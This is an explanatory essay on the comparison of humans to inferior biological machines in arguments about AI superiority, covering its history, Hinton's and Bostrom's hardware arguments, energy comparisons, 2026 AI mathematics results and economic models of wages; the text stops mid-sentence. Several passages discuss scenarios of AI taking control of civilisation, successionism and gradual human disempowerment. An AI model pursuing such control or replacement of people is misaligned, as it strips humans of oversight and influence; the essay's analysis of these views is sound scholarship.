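# Humans as Flawed Biological Machines: The Comparison in Arguments About AI Superiority and Human Obsolescence

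## What the comparison says and where it comes from

The machine comparison describes a human being as a biological machine that performs worse than a digital one. It appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), usually to support the conclusion that humans will become obsolete. People think slowly, forget, tire and make mistakes, the argument goes, and computers do so less, so computers will replace people. Such arguments tend to combine three separate claims: that machines perform better than people, that nobody will need people any longer, and that people matter less because something more capable exists. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and much of the dispute is about whether either of them follows from the first.

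Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a mild version of the comparison on 20 February 2026 at an event hosted by The Indian Express in New Delhi. Asked about the energy used to train large AI models, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing about twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Altman considered it unfair to compare the efficiency of an AI query with that of human thought without counting what went into making the human.

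This is at least arguable as a point about energy accounting, but it also puts a person and a model on one scale. It treats childhood as a training run, food as its fuel, and intelligence as a product measured by the energy needed to produce it. Altman drew no conclusion from this about jobs or human worth, and a speaker has to add several more steps to reach one.

### The argument in five steps

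Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human being is a machine.
2. Speed, precision and correctness decide how machines rank.
3. Digital machines score higher than people on these measures, or will do so.
4. Digital machines are therefore superior to people.
5. Whatever a superior machine outperforms is obsolete, so people are obsolete or will become so.

Only step 3 is entirely empirical. It concerns performance metrics, which measure how fast, accurately or cheaply a person or machine does a task. Researchers can check it one task at a time by testing the machine and comparing its score with a human baseline, the score of a specified group of people on the same test. The claim is already true for many tasks.

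Step 1 is conceptual. It depends partly on biology, but also on what "machine" means. If a machine is any system whose behaviour comes from the lawful interaction of its parts, then humans are probably machines, as are thunderstorms. If a machine has to be built by someone for a purpose, the case is much harder to make. Step 2 is also conceptual, because it sets a standard for ranking. Speed, precision and correctness are sensible criteria for calculators, but no test score can show whether they are sensible criteria for people.

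Step 4 is simple arithmetic if "superior" means only "higher scoring on these measures", but it becomes a moral claim that the scores don't support if the word means "a better kind of being". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related complaint that the rhetoric around the word "superhuman" erases what is most important about being human. Step 5 may be empirical or moral, depending on what "obsolete" means.

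Shapiro, a commentator on AI who once believed that machines would and should succeed humanity, now accepts much of the comparison but rejects that conclusion. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro calls people "organic machines", points out that telescopes and hydraulic presses have outperformed human eyes and muscles for generations, and still expects machines to surpass people on nearly every ability that matters. But Shapiro argues that "must take over the cosmos" does not follow from "superior". Some of the reasons concern what will happen, namely that people want to survive and no investor will pay for a replacement for humanity. Another concerns what ought to happen, as Shapiro asks by whose standard humanity counts as inferior or unworthy. If the prediction about investors turned out wrong, machines might replace people after all, but that question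 would still need an answer.

### Mechanism and computationalism

The claim that a human being is a machine draws on two philosophical doctrines. Mechanism is the view that living things, including people, work as machines do, through the lawful interaction of their parts. A mechanist expects to explain a heartbeat, a reflex and eventually a decision the way an engineer explains a pump. Computationalism is the more specific view that thinking is a kind of computation, a procedure that turns inputs into outputs according to rules. The same procedure can be carried out on silicon, with brass gears or on paper, so on this view thinking could run on something other than a brain.

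A person can be a mechanist without being a computationalist. Digestion is a mechanical process, but a computer simulation of a stomach does not digest food, and minds may be like stomachs in this respect. Someone who holds this view can agree that people are machines and still doubt that a brain and a computer do the same thing at different speeds. But if thought is computation, as computationalists believe, then brains and computers do the same kind of work, and it makes sense to ask which does it better.

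Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), extended this idea from thinking to personal identity. He held that a person is a pattern and a process that the body only supports: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay hostile to Moravec's project, quotes this line and objects that people's identities are bound up with their bodies, and that a mind with a machine's speed, memory and senses would have little in common with the person it came from. A computationalist can believe that a computer could think and still deny that a copy of their own thinking would be them.

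Neither mechanism nor computationalism implies a ranking. A mechanist can regard a cat and a clock as machines without thinking that either is a worse version of the other. The ranking comes from step 2, the choice of speed, precision and correctness as the standard, and it needs a separate defence.

### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Economic obsolescence means that nobody would pay a living wage for what a person can do. Predicting it is a forecast about wages and prices, which events can prove right or wrong. Political obsolescence means that institutions no longer depend on people and so stop answering to them. For example, a government that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their military service would have less reason to listen to them. Predicting this is also a forecast, in this case about power. Obsolescence of worth is the claim that people matter less, or should give way, because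 something more capable exists. This is a moral claim, so facts about wages or power cannot establish it on their own.

Either the economic or the political condition can occur without the other. A retired person may sell no labour but still have a pension, a vote and the protection of the courts. Enslaved people had no political standing, even though whole economies depended on their work. Neither condition determines how much a person matters, since otherwise retired people would matter less than employed people.

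These differences are easy to miss in ordinary talk about technology. People who call a typewriter obsolete usually mean both that few offices would buy one and that there is little point in keeping it. The two go together because a typewriter is there to be useful. Calling a person obsolete can add a judgement about their worth to a forecast about jobs.

### From La Mettrie to Turing

The claim that people are machines is much older than the claim that they are poor ones. In 1637, René Descartes treated the human body as a machine but exempted the reasoning mind. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, quote him as allowing that machines might do certain things as well as people or better. He thought they would still fail at others, because they act from the arrangement of their parts and without knowledge, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves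 on every occasion. Descartes thus accepted part of step 3, that machines can outscore people, but denied that this made them people's equals. He also could not conceive of a machine that could give an apt answer to whatever anyone said to it. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera observe that large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, now appear to do this.

In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie used medical observations to reject Descartes's exemption for the mind. Fever, sleep, food, wine and opium all change how a person thinks, and muscle goes on contracting after an animal has died, so living matter seemed to him to contain its own source of motion and to need no separate soul. This is a strong form of step 1. La Mettrie ranked machines by the intricacy of their organisation, which put people near the top. He compared the difference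 between a human being and an ape to the difference between an elaborate planetary clock and a simple watch. He knew of Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player and mechanical duck, and thought that a talking machine might one day follow, but he did not conclude that it would show its makers to be inferior. He concluded that people who accept being machines or animals among others will be less inclined to mistreat them.

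The idea that people rank below the things they make began with Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. His letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than plants and animals because people kept improving it. He argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. He predicted that machines would surpass people in power and even in self-control, and that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

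Butler added most of what La Mettrie had left out. He placed people at the lower end of a scale, described machines as rising along it, and concluded that machines would succeed humans. The letter is playful, and Butler gives two opposite verdicts. He says people might well live more comfortably as the domestic animals of kind machines than they do now, but a few lines later he calls for war to the death against every machine. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) takes up the hostile verdict. The New Atlantis recounts that its imaginary people destroy most of their machines to preserve their humanity.

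Butler had steam engines and watches in mind and could only guess at how a machine might think. By 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, could be more definite. In a talk in Manchester he said that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. He added that at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Turing applied step 3 to thought itself and tied it to a kind of device that already existed. He drew no moral about human worth, although he told BBC listeners the same year that people would feel greatly humbled if machines came to think better than they do. The philosopher Günther Anders soon called a feeling of this kind Promethean shame.

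### The same steps as a warning and as a welcome

Butler's two verdicts now have separate supporters. Moravec looked forward to a "postbiological" world that humanity's artificial offspring would inherit. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, whose book *Beyond Humanity* is also discussed in The New Atlantis, summarized their complaint about the human condition as "First we suffer, then we die." Dan Faggella, by Shapiro's account, believes people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. This is successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for superior machines to replace humanity. Others accept the same description of people and the same forecast about machines, but are appalled at the prospect of being replaced.

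In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) give some evidence of how often the argument comes up in public debate. For the paper's first version, from December 2025, they collected 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with researchers, executives and other public figures. Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI and broke it down into chains of reasoning, each a list of premises leading to a conclusion. A third model then compared the results and settled on one. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's conclusion required.

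A revision of September 2026 lists 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential or extinction risk, and sorts the chains by the mechanism they rely on. One mechanism nearly matches the five steps. In it, AI systems match or exceed human thinking across broad domains. Humans then have no unique and necessary role and become a "biological bottleneck". The systems can copy themselves and operate alone, or simply count as the next stage of development, and they take over the dominant role on Earth. Truong and colleagues count seven such chains, from six speakers. The phrase "biological bottleneck" comes from the language models' catalogue, and the guests may have put the point quite differently.

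The obsolescence chain appears only seven times, compared with 14 chains from 12 speakers for the more familiar warning that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals will push humanity aside. But on the narrower question of whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, the obsolescence chain is the most common pessimistic answer, with seven of 16. These counts do not measure opinion at large. In the 2025 version, men made up about 88 percent of the guests who discussed AI risk, and academics and technology executives together made up more than 60 percent.

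The revision also contains a purely economic version of the argument, in four chains, each from a different speaker. Machines overtake people in one occupation after another, demand for human labour falls, and the niches left for human workers shrink. This conclusion doesn't require AI to become humanity's successor, and it implies nothing about what people are worth.

The catalogue also shows that optimistic and pessimistic arguments can start from nearly the same premises. Four speakers reason that biological humans are fragile, that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, and that machines can therefore carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die. Truong and colleagues class these chains of reasoning as optimistic. Two speakers also start from fragile humans and durable machines but conclude that the long-term future belongs to machines, and the catalogue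 lists their chains as pessimistic.

Speakers differ in the value they put on the outcome, and they rarely state it. In the 2025 version, the models had to supply more than 90 percent of the moral premises. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, warned of "ikigai risk" (from a Japanese word for what makes life worth living), in which AI surpasses every human ability and people lose meaning and purpose. The models added the premise that such a loss would be bad. Faggella would instead need the premise that abler beings ought to take over, which would make Yampolskiy's forecast something to hope for.

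## The case that digital machines are better built than brains

Faggella's hope and Yampolskiy's fear both depend on step 3, the claim that digital machines outscore people or will. Besides citing test results on particular tasks, some researchers argue more generally that computers store knowledge, share it and carry signals in ways a brain cannot match. If they are right, practice and schooling will not close the gap.

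The argument does not require a computer to work as a brain does. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls brains "enormously complicated machines". It adds that the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat. On this view, a machine's ability to predict and steer the world is what matters, and someone who rejects computationalism can still accept that.

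### Knowledge that outlives its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes the best-known version of the case. A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units. Its knowledge consists of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections, and it learns by adjusting these weights. In a June 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton gave the example of a unit that changes from casting 2.4 votes for switching another unit on to casting 2.5.

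Hinton's argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from the separation of software and hardware. Engineers kept the two separate because they wanted computers to do exactly what people told them. Any working copy of the hardware will therefore run the same program in the same way. The weights are part of the software, and Hinton calls the knowledge in them immortal because it survives the destruction of any particular computer, as long as someone has kept a copy.

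A brain's knowledge is mortal because each person's neurons work slightly differently and connect differently, so a complete list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's 2022 statement that a mortal computation "dies with the hardware".

Copying also affects how fast a system can learn. Suppose a thousand computers run the same network with the same weights, *w*, and each reads a different part of the internet. Each computer works out how it would like to change the weights to take in what it has read. The computers then average these changes, and all of them adopt the result:

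*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*₁₀₀₀) / 1000

When a thousand copies of a model each read a different set of data and then average their weights, every copy learns something from all thousand sets. The averaging works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. The connections in two brains don't match up this way, so a teacher has to speak, write or demonstrate, and the learner has to adjust their own connections until they can produce similar results. Hinton calls this a "slow and painful process".

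Hinton estimates that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and that people in conversation transfer 10 bits a second at best. Two copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their connection strengths, according to an interview excerpt on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. That is as many bits as ten billion sentences. Hinton told Bartlett in their 2025 interview that digital systems are "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

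Hinton thinks this explains how GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, could use about a trillion connections to store thousands of times more knowledge than any one person holds in the brain's 100 trillion. To fit so much into so few connections, a network has to exploit what different subjects have in common. When Hinton asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, its answer was that both are chain reactions on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton expects finding such similarities to make machines more creative than people, because much creativity consists of seeing unusual analogies.

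The ratio of billions probably overstates the difference in useful learning. The trillion bits cover the whole message, including many weight changes that may have little effect on what the network does. The 100 bits are an estimate of a sentence's content, but the listener supplies much of its meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. "Car" takes only a few bytes to send because the listener already knows what a car is, so a single sentence can change a lot in the mind of someone who knows the subject.

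Language models also need much more text than people do. A person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, and Xie and Alanwar estimate that a large model trains on roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. Part of the benefit of pooling therefore only offsets how little a model learns from each example. However, people also learn from what they see. The same review cites a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already taken in about fifty times as much visual data as there is text in the largest training sets.

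Hinton concedes that a digital machine's immortality depends on chips that behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of electricity, while a brain uses very little. Brooke Gladstone, the interviewer in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, put the brain's power at about 30 watts, though a more common estimate is 20. Engineers can save power with analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying physical quantities such as electrical conductance. But *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that analog devices differ slightly from one another and that their stored weights may drift over time, so a network's weights cannot simply be copied between them. An artificial machine that used as little power as a brain might well be mortal too. Hinton's argument therefore compares digital hardware with analog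 hardware, which includes brains.

Hinton does not treat the superiority of digital systems as good news either. According to the abstract, the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that such systems never want to take control. At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton said that there is "a lot more to a being than intelligence" and complained that nobody was putting much effort into making machines that care about people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

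### Faster parts and more of them

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, gave a list of hardware advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014). Four of them are easy to put side by side:

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second along a nerve fibre | Up to 300 million metres a second, using light |
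| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, which have to fit in a skull | No fixed limit, and a computer can fill a warehouse |
| Working memory | Four or five items at once | As much as the owner installs |

Signal speed matters partly because it limits size. Signals would be slow to cross a very large brain, whereas a computer can use light to send them across a building with little delay. Bostrom also pointed out that electronic parts are more reliable than neurons and can be replaced or upgraded.

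A processor switches ten million times faster than a neuron, but a brain's neurons all work at once, so the whole computer is not ten million times faster than the whole brain. *Artificial Stupidity* cites Bostrom's estimate that a brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second. The kind of AI chip that companies bought in large numbers in 2024 performs about 10^15, so if the two kinds of operation are comparable, about a hundred chips would match that upper estimate. Together they would draw about 70,000 watts, roughly 3,500 times as much as a brain.

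### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much of the brain's large capacity appears in what people do. It reviews measurements from most of a century and arrives at about 10 bits per second, which is equivalent to choosing one of roughly a thousand possible actions every second.

Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, since a reader can often guess the next letter. The rate is therefore:

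2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The typist relies on this predictability, and slows down sharply when typing random letters.

Rates are similarly low when people are only memorising, so slow fingers do not seem to be the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one before starting to solve it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards reached about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised strings of ones and zeros reached 5. The highest figures in the review are 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

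The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, and they find no good explanation for why so little of this reaches behaviour. They reject the idea that neurons are simply poor components, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. They suspect that the bottleneck comes from having to think about one thing at a time, perhaps because brains first evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place. This makes it harder to attribute human slowness simply to the items on Bostrom's list. Replacing neurons with faster parts might not help much if the system still followed one train of thought.

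Xie and Alanwar report an objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who say the estimate leaves out the movements people control without thinking. They say controlling these movements occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

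The figure also depends on which differences in behaviour count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as a rate of task-relevant information, meaning distinctions that affect the task's outcome. Zheng and Meister treat how hard a typist strikes a key as noise because it doesn't change the text, though for a pianist the force of each keystroke is a large part of the performance. They acknowledge that information throughput would be hard to define for activities such as dancing and dreaming.

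The same formula gives a fairer comparison with machines than Hinton's figure in the billions. Commercial services can run a language model at 80 words a second, or 400 bits per second. That is 40 times the typist's rate, and an operator can run thousands of copies. But the formula measures only the amount of text, not its quality.

Zheng and Meister go further and predict that machines will excel at any task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years. They expect engineers eventually to rebuild the roads for machines that process kilobits per second, and they say people should then stay off them, as snails should stay off motorways. More computing power does not guarantee success at every task, so the prediction needs more support than they give it. They also say that 10 bits per second was enough for human ancestors to survive because their world changed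 slowly. The snail comparison could therefore mean that people become too slow only when someone builds a faster world around them.

### The energy needed to raise a person

Speaking in New Delhi, Sam Altman challenged the brain's seemingly clear advantage in energy use, which Hinton concedes. Altman counted both a person's upbringing and the evolution of the "hundred billion people" who have ever lived as part of the energy needed to train a human. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that the fair comparison is between a trained model and a person each answering a question, and that AI has probably caught up on this measure.

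A human brain that runs at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 20 years. A whole body on 2,000 kilocalories a day runs at about 97 watts and uses about 17,000 kWh over the same period. That daily intake slightly overstates what a small child eats, and the total leaves out the energy used to grow food and heat schools.

The figures for models are less certain. Gizmodo, in *Sam Altman* (2026), complained that no regulation makes data centres disclose their energy use, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 310 million kWh. That is roughly the energy in the food that 18,000 people eat from birth to the age of 20. Altman said in June 2025 that a single ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh). Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that this was before OpenAI released GPT-5, and that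 harder requests use more.

Which side uses less energy depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | People | AI | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upbringing and one training run | 17,000 kWh | 310 million kWh | People |
| One upbringing, and one user's share of a model with 100 million users | 17,000 kWh | 3 kWh | AI |
| One answer that takes a person five minutes, whole body | 8 Wh | 0.34 Wh | AI |
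| 100 billion upbringings and one training run | 1.7 quadrillion kWh | 310 million kWh | AI |
| The same total divided among 8 billion living people, and one training run | 210,000 kWh | 310 million kWh | People |

Altman's narrower claim holds for many questions. At 20 watts, a brain uses a query's 0.34 Wh in about a minute, and a whole body uses it in 13 seconds. If a person needs longer than that to answer, the query takes less energy. However, people use nearly all of this energy whether or not they are answering a question, so the query adds to the total. It would save energy only if there were fewer people, which is one reason the comparison alarms its critics.

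Altman's appeal to evolution has a more obvious flaw. Tom's Hardware asked why AI's total should not also include the energy used in human evolution and the Renaissance, since people invented the computer. Language models also learn from what people have written. If we count that energy on both sides, it cancels out, and the comparison returns to 17,000 kWh against 310 million kWh.

Other critics thought that, whether or not the arithmetic was right, the energy used in raising a child should not be counted as energy spent on producing intelligence. Tom's Hardware cites commentators who called it dehumanising to reduce childhood, learning and growth to their energy inputs. A company trains a model to use it afterwards, and the energy would be wasted if nobody ever did. Parents do not usually feed a child to get answers 20 years later. Most of the 17,000 kWh keeps the child alive during years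 that matter to the child at the time, so it is not wasted even if the child dies at ten.

Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, tries to keep the energy comparison without that implication. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions hidden players and tries to identify which of them is lying. Winchell's version also shows the interrogator how much energy each answer took. Winchell responds to the charge of dehumanisation by saying that the test is meant to find the right tool for a job, and that people will always want some contact with other people, however much energy that takes. This reply protects people only as suppliers of something that other people want, whereas the critics objected to treating a person as a tool at all.

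### Mathematics in 2026

The engineering case implies that machines will overtake people, and the clearest confirmation has come from mathematics. At the New York conference in May 2026, Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Lichtenberg reports the reasoning that mathematics is a closed system, so an AI can make up its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures without new outside data. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, improved in a similar way once it began to generate its own games.

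Major results followed within months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, although credit for the method is disputed. Together the agents did about a century of continuous work in less than four days. This is the advantage of copying that Hinton described, before counting anything the agents might gain by pooling their weights.

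The proof of the Riemann hypothesis combines speed with correctness. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 25 November there was a version with 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed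 by computer.

This is strong evidence for step 3, because a machine contributed at the highest level to work that people had long regarded as a supreme test of human reasoning. Mathematicians now disagree about what is left for them to do. The achievement belongs to Alpöge and Claude together. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

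The result is certain because Lean checks the proof. A language model can make mistakes while searching for a proof, as a mathematician can, but Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Pairing a fast, fallible searcher with a strict checker is very powerful where such a checker exists. A doctor choosing a treatment or a judge passing sentence has no comparable check, so a machine that took over their work could be just as fast, but no one could certify that its decisions were right.

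## The fear that people who are outperformed will not be needed

An employer can replace a person with a machine that does the job well enough at a lower price, even without proof that its work is right. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, based a warning on this in a Guardian article, "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". In the version printed in the Guardian Weekly, *Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud (2025) says that people could lose control of civilisation without any plot by rogue AIs. If AI and robotics keep improving, developers will build better replacements for people as workers, decision-makers, artists and even friends.

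The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* quotes Duvenaud's forecast of how it would feel to no longer be needed. In his forecast, friends lose their jobs and struggle to find others. Companies stop hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and people who still have jobs spend more and more of their time accepting an AI assistant's suggestions.

The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Duvenaud, Jan Kulveit and others, gives the full argument. The title refers to humans losing influence over society in small steps, without any AI seizing power. The paper starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and both need the public's cooperation. If a government ignores people's votes and legal rights, it risks strikes, unpaid taxes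 and mutiny. If machines supply the work, the revenue and the enforcement, much of that pressure disappears. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument a decade earlier in *Homo Deus* (2015). He thought that governments had given ordinary people votes, schools and hospitals at a time when states needed many soldiers and factory workers, and might lose interest in them once algorithms and drones took over that work. He warned of a "useless class" of unemployable people.

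### How the economy, the state and culture could drift away

When machines are cheaper than workers, a firm that keeps its staff loses customers to firms that switch. Economic competition therefore pressures even owners who would rather employ people to replace them. Most people live on wages, so as wages shrink they can buy less, and companies earn more by supplying one another and the owners of machines. Ordinary people then have less influence on what the economy produces.

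The state could come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of wages. Oil-funded governments give a rough idea of the result, since they need little money from their citizens and often give them little say. Automated police and soldiers could also remove a check on rulers, who now have to worry that a human army will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government might still pay a universal basic income, but Duvenaud expects that many people with no other income would become something like full-time activists, because a group could get richer only by persuading the government to pay it more.

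Until recently, songs, news and political ideas came from people and spread through them, which limited how far a culture could drift from what people can live with. If AI systems write most of what people read and also keep them company, ideas may spread because they suit the systems or their owners. In *Obsolescence without hostility* (*AI & Society*, 2026), Ankit Mishra takes this worry further. If machines outdo people in production, government and creative work and no longer need their help, human action stops being "causally load-bearing", meaning it no longer affects how things turn out. No one has to force people out, because competition keeps selecting whatever works best. Mishra calls this "extinction by success" and is mainly concerned with the loss of meaning, which is separate from the loss of power.

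Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Voters could tax AI companies to make up for lost wages, but a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has reason to put their interests ahead of voters'. Kulveit and Duvenaud therefore warn that people's loss of influence could become permanent.

That last step needs more support than the earlier ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate decisions and still keep the right to overrule or replace the machines. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to take back authority. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, though the speed of progress in 2026 makes that assumption easier to accept.

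The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway found its oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong courts, parties and trade unions. So a government can have an independent source of money and still answer to its citizens. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and no democracy has yet had a government that hardly needed its people.

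### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

The economic part of the warning assumes that people whom machines outperform will have no paid work. Economists have had a reply since 1817, when David Ricardo published the theory of comparative advantage. Under this theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one product each must give up to make another.

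Suppose that an AI system and a person can both write reports and make designs:

| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Reports given up for each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The AI is 100 times as fast as the person at writing reports and 62.5 times as fast at making designs. But in the time each takes to make one design, the person could write only 1.25 reports and the AI could write 2, so the person should make designs. If a design trades for 1.5 reports, the person can make 0.8 designs in an hour and trade them for 1.2 reports, instead of writing one report. The AI's owner also gains, because the AI can write 1.6 reports in the time it would need to make those 0.8 designs.

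However, the AI can make 0.8 designs in 0.8 ÷ 50 = 0.016 hours, or about 58 seconds. Nobody will pay more for an hour of the person's work than 58 seconds of the AI's time costs. The person can earn at most 1.6 cents an hour if the AI's time costs 1 dollar an hour, and at most 16 dollars if it costs 1,000 dollars. They can earn 10 dollars an hour only if the AI's time costs at least 625 dollars an hour.

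According to the theory of comparative advantage, a person outperformed by AI always has something to sell. They can live on the proceeds, however, only if the AI's time is expensive. Optimists think it may be, because computing power is limited and has many valuable uses. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts the theory but points out that it is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food.

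### What economists' models predict about wages

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, models an economy that has artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whose computing power, or "compute", grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough compute.

The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which Restrepo suggests might include hospitality, literature and academic economics. Growth would stall if any bottleneck work were left entirely to people, because their number is fixed, so machines eventually take part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, or work alongside machines on bottlenecks.

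Either way, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker sets a ceiling on the worker's wage. For people who compete directly with machines, the long-run wage is

wage = price of a unit of compute × units needed to do the same work

As in the example with designs and reports, people earn most by doing whatever work would take a machine the most compute. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than the compute needed to automate their jobs would cost, because otherwise someone would automate them.

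Wages then stop growing with the economy. If *H* is the compute needed to replace everyone's work and *Q* is the compute that exists, labour's share of income can be no more than *H* / (*Q* + *H*). *H* is fixed while *Q* keeps growing, so the share falls towards zero. Restrepo puts a brain's computing power at up to 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^28 for eight billion people. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second.

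On these numbers, that limit may be far away. Restrepo puts all existing computers at 10^21 operations. Humanity's total is thousands of times larger, even at 10^15 operations per brain, the bottom of the range. But the share could fall much sooner if a machine can do a person's job with far less compute than a brain uses.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If their work were worth less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy total output is already as high as possible, so they must earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone.

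Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, find this conclusion "much less assured". They note that it compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The discussants also doubt that companies would keep paying people what their work is worth if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. Duvenaud shares this concern, and a model that assumes competitive markets cannot address it.

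Barnett's pessimism comes from scarce land and energy, which could also break the argument about the zone, as Restrepo acknowledges. People in the zone need somewhere to live and grow food, and they would have to outbid data centres for it. Barnett uses a standard equation in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and a fixed amount of land. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, and it is proportional to

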